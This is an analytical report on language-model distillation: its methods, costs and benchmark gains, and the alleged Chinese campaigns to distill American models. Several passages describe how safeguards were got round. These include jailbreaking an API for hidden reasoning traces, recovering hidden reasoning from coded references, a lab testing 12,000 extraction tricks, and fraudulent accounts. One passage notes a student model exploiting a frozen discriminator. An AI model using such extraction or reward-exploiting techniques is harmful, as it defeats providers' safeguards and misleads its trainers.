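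On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with the teacher's detailed knowledge. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then goes through it and assigns a probability to every token the student chose. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed a general form of the method to deal with compounding errors. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab uses, each token earns the reward

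$$r_n = \ln p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}) - \ln q(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

This time the student wrote $y$. The reward is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, and negative when it gives a lower one. At a temperature of 1, the scores from the example produce a reward of ln 0.047 − ln 0.245, or about −1.7, if the student writes "Sydney", and about +0.3 if it writes "Canberra".

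Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong. In distillation, a teacher model can score each token. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a small model was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan and treated the question as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The larger teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding tokens.

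The teacher's detailed feedback saves a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who reached a higher mathematics score with about 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation than with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. But *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the method works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. Song and Zheng report that a teacher becomes less accurate at continuing a student's mathematical reasoning as the student's part gets longer.

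A copier needs the teacher's probability for each token the student chose, and an API that returns only sampled text doesn't provide it. A short list of the most likely tokens would often leave out the student's mistakes, which are the tokens that most need scores. The two models may also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their probabilities hard to compare even when both are visible.

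Black-box versions need only the teacher's text. Without the teacher's probabilities, they judge the student's answer as a whole. In the simplest version, the teacher grades the answer. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes one such method, OVD, as expensive because it repeatedly queries the teacher for verbal scores on the student's new attempts. Song and Zheng describe another method that compares the teacher's and student's answers to a prompt, turns the differences into a checklist and rewards the student for meeting it.

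Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) trains a separate judge. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a second model, the discriminator, to give the teacher's answers higher scores than the student's. It minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

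where $D$ is the score the discriminator gives an answer and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The student then uses $D$ as its reward in reinforcement learning, which pushes it to write answers that the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's. The discriminator has to keep training alongside the student. When the researchers froze it, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's.

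Students trained with GAD scored somewhat higher than students fine-tuned on the same answers, but the test measured the quality of chat replies, as judged by another model, and gives little evidence about hard reasoning. When a method needs to query the teacher may matter more to a program that serves its model. OVD needs the teacher throughout training, so closing the copier's accounts would interrupt training. GAD reuses stored answers, so a copier who has already saved them can continue after losing access.

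### What the answers cost

One million answers of 10,000 tokens each total 10 billion tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $20 per million tokens, they would cost $200,000. The total depends heavily on the model's price. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

Published estimates of the size of real data sets vary widely. The token counts in the table come from the sources, and each dollar figure is its token count multiplied by the same $20 price.

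| Data set | Tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for R1's students, at 5,000 tokens each (Epoch AI) | 4 billion | $80,000 |
| Examples for fine-tuning R1 itself, at 8,000 tokens each (Epoch AI) | 6.4 billion | $128,000 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set (Lambert) | 20 billion | $400,000 |
| Two of the campaigns Anthropic reported (Lambert) | 150–400 billion | $3–8 million |

The first two rows appear to describe the same 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek used both to fine-tune R1 and to train the students. The estimates differ because Epoch AI assumed different average lengths. Neither figure includes text bought from another company.

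*Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a family of open models from Lambert's institute, with public post-training data. Lambert puts the fine-tuning set at 20 billion tokens and thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. The larger set would cost $4 million at this price. His institute instead produced its synthetic data with millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with cloud credits. A developer short of chips can buy answers, and Lambert considers this one of the main attractions of distillation for Chinese laboratories, since getting access to a restricted API is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors.

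His estimate for the campaigns assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each of about 16 million exchanges, nearly all of them by the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax. The $3–8 million figure is probably somewhat high, because an exchange includes the customer's own text, which providers usually price lower than the model's.

Even the top of that range is small beside the cost of building a frontier model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Roughly $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Eight million dollars is 1.6% of the cost of those final runs and 0.16% of the total. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost between $2.6 million and $6.5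 million, which is 2% to 5% of the $141 million it spent on research computing in the year to September 2025.

Grading at scale costs more. Having a frontier model read all 2 trillion tokens from R1's first round of reinforcement learning would cost $10 million, at an assumed $5 per million tokens, not counting the cost of writing the grades. This supports Lambert's claim that Chinese laboratories cannot afford to use the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, though a copier could have those models grade a small sample and train a cheaper judge on the results.

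The price of the answers also excludes the student's other training costs. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek spent about $5.3 million on computing to pre-train V3, the model from which it made R1, and about $1 million on the later training. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reports that DeepSeek has since put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which is too little to include V3. These figures cover only the computing for the training runs, not salaries or failed experiments. A copier can avoid the cost of pre-training by starting from an open-weight model, but still has to pay for the reinforcement learning and for people who know how to do it.

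## How much of the teacher's ability the student gains

The best-documented distillation of a strong reasoning model is DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for six students, four of them based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students after fine-tuning them, so their scores measure what imitation alone can transfer.

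The table covers four tests. AIME 2024 is a math competition for strong American high-school students. MATH here means 500 problems from the benchmark of that name. GPQA has PhD-level science questions with four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25%. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
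| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The largest Qwen student reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% of its scores on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The student does nearly as much computing per token as R1, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

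DeepSeek's comparison doesn't include the Qwen2.5 models before distillation, so the gain has to be estimated from similar models. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, from the previous generation, scored 7.9% on AIME 2024, while the 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5%. Some of that difference probably comes from the student's newer starting model.

The 32-billion-parameter model allows a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek trained two copies of the same starting model. One learned to imitate R1. The other had no teacher and learned by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, each with 512 attempts at problems, or more than five million attempts in all. The copy that imitated R1 scored 26 points higher on AIME, 17 higher on LiveCodeBench, 7 higher on GPQA and 3 higher on MATH.

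### From test scores to savings in computing

Policymakers care less about test scores than about how much distillation helps a developer with fewer chips. Epoch AI therefore expressed the R1 students' results as savings in pre-training compute. The saving is the compute an ordinary model needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute used for the distilled model that reached it. The teacher's own training is excluded because the developer distilling it didn't have to supply that compute.

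The saving was several-fold on GPQA and "multiple orders of magnitude", meaning at least a hundredfold, on MATH. Epoch AI found this difference suspicious and took it as a warning against relying on a single test.

Part of the difference probably comes from the conversion itself. If scores rise steadily as compute grows, then

$$\text{saving} = 10^{\,(\text{points gained by distillation})\,/\,(\text{points gained per tenfold increase in compute})}$$

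Suppose distillation adds 10 points to a model's test score. If ten times the compute would add 20 points on that test, distillation gives about a threefold saving in compute. If it would add only 5, the same 10 points are a hundredfold saving. MATH is probably closer to the second case, because good models already score above 90%, which leaves little room for more compute to help. GPQA depends more on scientific knowledge, which a model mostly acquires in pre-training, so extra compute should keep raising scores there.

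The MATH figure probably also overstates the teacher's contribution, because the 32-billion-parameter model that practiced without a teacher scored 91.6%, less than three points below the distilled model.

To estimate how much compute distillation saves across a broad set of abilities, Epoch AI looked for models that needed fewer resources but kept about 95% of the original's performance, and found two rough cases. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats that figure as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models they came from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Neither the reduction in training data nor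 the reduction in weights is easy to convert into compute. Epoch AI concluded, with little confidence, that distillation can broadly reduce the compute needed by several-fold.

Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation cut the compute needed fivefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could perform as if it had half, which would leave it behind but much closer. The saving is larger for a developer that wants only one narrow skill.

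### Student size

The scores in the table fall each time the student gets smaller, slowly at first and then steeply. Between the 32-billion-parameter student and the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the AIME score drops 44 points and the MATH score drops 10. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

Small students often lose reliability before they lose the ability altogether. When DeepSeek had each model try every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3%, the same as the 32-billion-parameter one.

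*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured the students' gains directly, with scores from before and after training. It used Qwen3-8B as the teacher for three smaller Qwen3 models, trained by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every token the student writes. The figures below are averages over three sets of mathematics problems. The models answered directly in one version of the experiment and reasoned at length first in the other.

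| Student | Direct answers, before and after (teacher 59.5%) | Long reasoning, before and after (teacher 85.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 42.7% → 54.9% | 53.2% → 65.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 29.4% → 44.0% | 35.8% → 39.2% |
| 0.6 billion | 4.8% → 32.8% | 23.8% → 29.4% |

Every student improved, but the smaller ones ended much further below the teacher. The smallest student's large gain with direct answers came partly from learning to write its answer in a recognizable form.

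The researchers also gave each student 32 or 48 tries at every problem before distillation and recorded which ones it solved at least once. After distillation, no student's success rate on a single try exceeded the share of problems it had solved at least once before. Problems that a student had never solved beforehand accounted for at most an eighth of its improvement. Distillation mostly made students reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

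The smallest students that reasoned at length also began to write without stopping. Many reached the correct value early but kept writing until they hit the length limit, without giving an answer. The teacher's scores could not correct this because they almost never favored stopping at any point in these overlong responses.

This ceiling may be lower than the one for a student that imitates the teacher's text, because that student sees complete solutions to problems it can't solve itself. *Solving Without Stopping* did not test imitation training at length.

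### Teachers that are too strong

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's performance changes as its teacher improves. They pre-trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on English web text, some in the ordinary way and some with a teacher's full token probabilities. They judged each model by its loss on unseen text, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. The student's loss followed a formula that can be written as

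$$L_S = L_T + k(L_T)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's, $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trained on. $A$, $B$, α, β and γ are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

The second term measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. But the factor $k$ (which also depends on how well the student would have done without a teacher) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At first, improving the teacher lowers $L_T$ by more than it raises the second term, so the student's loss falls. Past a certain point, the imitation gets worse faster than the teacher gets better, and the student's loss rises.

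The point at which a stronger teacher stops helping depends on the student. A larger student, or one with more text to train on, can make use of a stronger teacher. This limit therefore least constrains a well-funded laboratory whose own model is nearly as good as the one it copies.

The formula also shows when distillation is worth doing. If a developer has to train the teacher too, and wants only one student, ordinary training gives a better result for the same compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better result until the student has seen enough text for ordinary training to catch up, which takes longer for larger students. A copier always has an existing teacher, because another company has paid to train it. But the copier lacks the teacher's token probabilities, and predicting web text is very different from solving problems. Song and Zheng add that these laws describe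 pre-training on a fixed body of text and don't show what happens when a student trains on its own attempts.

### Style, skills and facts

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT seemed to show that imitation was cheap and nearly complete. The makers of Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, claimed that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly ones that users had posted online.

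In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of general knowledge, trivia and programming, the imitators did no better than their starting models, and more imitation data made them worse on some tests. The raters had evidently rewarded the style of the answers. For example, when asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The imitator's answer had the same layout and confidence but was wrong throughout.

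Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 trivia questions with answers and trained a model only on those, which raised the model's accuracy on a standard trivia test close to ChatGPT's. So few examples can't have contained most of the facts in the test, so the model probably learned mainly how to retrieve and state facts it already had.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that closing the gap in general ability between student and teacher would take either an enormous and varied set of the teacher's answers or a better starting model, and recommended improving the starting model. In its experiments, scores rose steadily with larger starting models but not with more imitation data.

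Two years later, R1's students trained on about 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the largest training set in the 2023 study, and started from Qwen2.5 models, which were far better than the models available in 2023. The text was also different, mostly problem-solving with the full reasoning trace attached. In one of the published examples, R1 plans a small Python program that stores words and definitions. Before writing the final code, it considers whether capital letters matter, works through the sample inputs, and considers what should happen if someone enters an empty word. Habits like these can help a student solve problems it has never seen, which the layout of a chat answer cannot do.

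DeepSeek changed the amount of text, the kind of text and the starting models together, so its results cannot show how much the traces contributed. The smaller experiments that compared answers alone with worked steps suggest that the traces helped a lot, at least in mathematics.

Reasoning helps much less with recalling facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but 16 points lower on GPQA, which requires knowledge of science as well as reasoning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models also often do worse on tasks that involve recalling knowledge. Distilled models in general may be tuned to particular tests and weaker outside them. A copier can still get facts in a chosen field by asking the teacher about it, but has to ask about each part of the field.

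### What more training of the same model cannot add

DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning could substantially raise the scores of R1's students, but left this for others to try. Epoch AI agrees with Lambert that a developer probably cannot skip this step. The published comparisons show that a mid-sized model did worse with reinforcement learning alone than with distillation alone, but they don't measure how much reinforcement learning adds after distillation.

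*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, October 2026) bears on the related question of whether more imitation can make up for a student that is too small. The teacher was a small model inside a harness, rather than a stronger model. A harness is a program that calls the model many times and keeps track of the results. On competition mathematics, the harness had Qwen3-1.7B write many separate solutions and then merge them in stages. It solved 43.6% of the problems with 85 calls per problem, compared with about 31% for a single attempt by the same model.

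The researchers then trained another copy of Qwen3-1.7B on complete transcripts of these runs, so that it would do all the work in one go. It leveled off at about 36%. More transcripts, different mixtures of training data and longer training did not bring it up to the teacher's level, and adjusting more of its weights added only about two points. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of transcripts did better than the teacher. Some of its lead may come from ability it had before this training, since larger Qwen3 models are better at mathematics.

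In experiments with tiny models on bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, larger students also came closer to the teacher, and some outperformed it. When students learned a systematic search through the puzzle's possible moves, none matched the teacher, but the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as student size increased.

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a proof about finding routes through a network of one-way links. A model can easily check whether one link exists. A harness can repeat this check, keep a list of the places it has reached, and so work out whether any route joins two points. Unless a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation is false, no setting of the weights lets a model with a fixed number of layers do this for every network while writing only a few steps of reasoning, so more training cannot help.

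Longer reasoning can close the gap between a model on its own and the same model in a harness. On arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, a model trained to write out only a few of the steps did far worse than it did in a harness, but it caught up once it had learned to write out 19. This is another reason full reasoning traces are valuable. They teach a student to spread over many tokens a computation that it could not finish in a few.

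### How a student can pass its teacher

There are several ways for a student to surpass the teacher it imitates. One is to use a better or larger model as the student, as Gai and colleagues did. Such a student may already have abilities the teacher lacks and need only the skill that the teacher's examples demonstrate.

Another way is to select the examples. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on a typical attempt, but it solved 90% at least once in 64 attempts. If a copier asks each question many times and discards the wrong answers it finds, the student trains on better answers than the teacher typically gives. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, and is much harder for legal advice or research plans.

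Students sometimes outperform their teachers without any selection. In some runs by Busbridge and colleagues, the student ended with a lower loss than its teacher, even though in their formula the teacher's loss is the limit for a very large student. One explanation they cite for distillation's benefits is that a teacher's probabilities are less noisy than raw text, which would let a student learn the pattern without copying every error.

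A student could also learn from several teachers, each the best at a different skill. Song and Zheng caution that a student taught by good specialists does not automatically keep all their strengths. Once a student has caught up in a skill, its developer can continue training it with reinforcement learning, and the teacher's ability then no longer limits it.

This favors a copier already close behind. It gains fewer points from distillation than a weak developer does, but it has the starting model, checking programs and reinforcement learning needed to go beyond what it copied.

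### The experiment nobody has run

None of the students in these results was a frontier model. R1's largest student had 70 billion weights, the scaling laws cover students only up to 12.6 billion, and most of the other students were even smaller. The decisive test would be to train the same frontier-scale model twice, with and without another model's outputs, but CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot do this.

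To run the test on the Chinese models that CNAS worries about, an analyst would need the developer's starting model and training data, which are secret, and the distilled text, which is split among the American companies that served it. CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at today's prices, even if the analyst had all of this. Epoch AI projects that a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

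The answer might also change soon. Copiers once mainly wanted reasoning traces, but they now also use American models to write new problems, clean data and grade other models' work. CNAS expects a grader's help to differ greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and problems that take 10 million.

The cost objection is strongest if the copied text goes into pre-training. If the text is used only in later stages, both versions could start from the same pre-trained model, and only those cheaper stages would need to run twice. CNAS itself recommends smaller controlled experiments across different methods and model sizes. These would provide reference points even if the results don't carry over exactly to the largest models. A frontier developer is better placed than any outsider to run them because it already has a teacher, a starting model and the training data, and can collect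 as many of its own model's answers as it likes.

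## The campaigns alleged since DeepSeek-R1 and how much they explain

Outsiders cannot run that experiment on a Chinese model, so the case that distillation helped to build one rests mostly on accusations. American companies and agencies have made many since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the Chinese government and some of the accused have responded. The evidence makes it very likely that several Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale, but it is much less clear how good their models would have been without those answers.

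### R1 and the first suspicions

R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, and anyone could download it. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* recounts that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation by the end of the month. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had seen people it believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. Neither company published the account records behind its suspicions.

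OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from customers. According to Interconnects, OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of obtaining them by jailbreaking the API, or writing prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Stolen traces would have explained how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI previewed its own.

Some Chinese researchers were openly training on o1's answers by then. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the 10,750 examples this gave them in Chinese and English. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. Because Chinese teams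 could get o1's answers and thought them worth training on, OpenAI's suspicion of DeepSeek is plausible, but the paper is not evidence of what DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek's best defense is R1-Zero, the model it built before R1. DeepSeek took the pre-trained version of its V3 model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on problems with checkable answers. A program rewarded correct results and the required layout, and the model was shown no worked solutions. During training, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work. R1-Zero then produced the first reasoning examples for R1. If this account is accurate, DeepSeek did not need o1's traces. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who doubts that distillation explains Chinese progress, cites R1-Zero for this reason.

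*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 after peer review, during which DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's pre-training data included web pages containing text written by OpenAI's models. Users had noticed that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which could result from either deliberate distillation or careless web collection. By DeepSeek's account, however, V3's pre-training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI previewed o1, so the data could not have included o1's reasoning.

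Outsiders can test DeepSeek's method but cannot inspect its data, so this defense depends on the company's own description of that data. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be certain R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked well enough without those examples. The published evidence on the original R1 therefore favors DeepSeek, though the evidence against it remains private.

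### The accusations of 2026

The accusations became broader and more detailed a year later. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter that OpenAI sent on February 12, 2026, to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. It also said that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces and were using longer pipelines that also taught a model which answers to prefer.

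Google reported an attack on its Gemini models involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. That is a small campaign. At 5,000 tokens per answer, it would have produced half a billion tokens, an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates the models distilled from R1 were trained on.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. In others, it had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, or answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released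 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The US government took up the complaint in April with the White House memorandum, written by the science adviser Michael Kratsios. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his warning that copying can also strip out guardrails meant to keep a model's answers ideologically neutral. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* describes a later State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

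In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, saying that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and list the skills each company sought and the models it used. For example, they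 allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's summary, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, makes the most detailed accusations. The table compares its counts with the company's earlier ones. Every figure is a minimum, and the figures cover different periods.

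| Company | Exchanges reported earlier in 2026 | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (June) | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million (February) | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 (February) | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
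| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million (February) | no count | |
| SenseTime | none | no count | |

Anthropic says that Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request, and that it saved the results as fine-tuning examples for its Qwen models. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

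Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Claude's API returns a coded reference instead of the raw trace, which serves the same purpose as OpenAI's encrypted reasoning. The two companies saved these references and prompted Claude in new sessions to turn them back into full traces. Another laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

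Moonshot and DeepSeek are also accused of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek picked out users who reached its models through certain programming tools and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. Both companies saved exchanges for training.

Other companies got their data less directly. Xiaomi replayed its own users' programming sessions through Claude to get better answers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that the reseller's purpose was to collect the traffic.

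### China's replies

Chinese officials mostly call the accusations baseless, while defending distillation as normal practice. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, appeared on July 27, eleven days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and amid American threats of sanctions. The ministry argued that the US was ignoring how short the gap between American and Chinese releases had become, and that some Chinese models already led the world. It added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

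Officials were a little more flexible in private. NDTV reported that at talks in Chengdu that July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitment.

After the September advisory, the ministry threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) write that the agencies provided no evidence. They quote Liu Wei, a laboratory director at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who accuses Washington of treating commercial competition as a security threat to justify sanctions and of applying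 different standards to American companies.

The charge of a double standard has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, the American company whose guide to distillation appears above, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines needed no false accounts to use it, and the comparison doesn't rebut the complaint about fraud.

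### Testing the evidence

Every exchange count comes from the company making the accusation. SCSP labels them "provider-reported allegations", and no outsider has audited them. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, because it has long supported limits on chip exports to China and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for those limits.

The Alibaba figures depend heavily on attribution. The June and September counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. If the June count was complete, Alibaba must have sent at least 122 million more exchanges between June 6 and the end of July. That would be more than 2 million a day, close to the reported peak, for eight weeks. Alternatively, Anthropic may have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after June. Neither explanation casts doubt on a large campaign, but the count could change again.

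Exchange counts are also a poor measure of training data, because they could overstate or understate how much text reached a student model. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its infrastructure and reinforcement-learning tasks. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to answer customers, and Anthropic doesn't say how many became training examples. Purchased transcripts, however, would not appear in the buyer's own traffic.

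There is stronger evidence for who sent the requests than for how they used the answers. In February, Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. Such evidence is unlikely to be coincidental, although Anthropic has not released the underlying records.

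NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* relays a report by The Information that Chinese authorities have opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the forwarding of users' queries to Claude. Anthropic had described forwarded requests that contained police records and a Chinese technology company's plans, so the authorities had their own reasons to investigate. The investigations don't prove the allegation, but they suggest that Beijing doesn't think it was made up.

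The advisory's details are weaker than its confident tone suggests. It states that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Those later models cannot have been used to train the original R1 or V3.

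They could have helped to train later versions. DeepSeek kept both names for its updates, releasing a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May and further versions of V3 later that year. That would explain the list except for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released after "mid-2025", when the agencies say the period ended. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one entry.

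The list also omits o1, the model at the center of the original suspicion. Of the models it names, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before R1, but neither produced long reasoning traces like o1's. So the advisory supports the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models in 2025, but not that R1 learned to reason from OpenAI.

Other entries have similar problems. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 first came out. Here too the claim may concern a later version of M2. Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which can be used without any evasion. This suggests that the agencies were recording every American model a company had used, whether or not the use broke any rules.

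Moonshot allegedly extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on July 16. Lambert considers the claim unlikely because of the timing, and Moonshot has denied it. Five weeks would be enough to collect answers and run a last round of fine-tuning, but far too little to pre-train a frontier model on them. If Moonshot did use Fable 5's answers, it was probably to fine-tune a model that was nearly finished.

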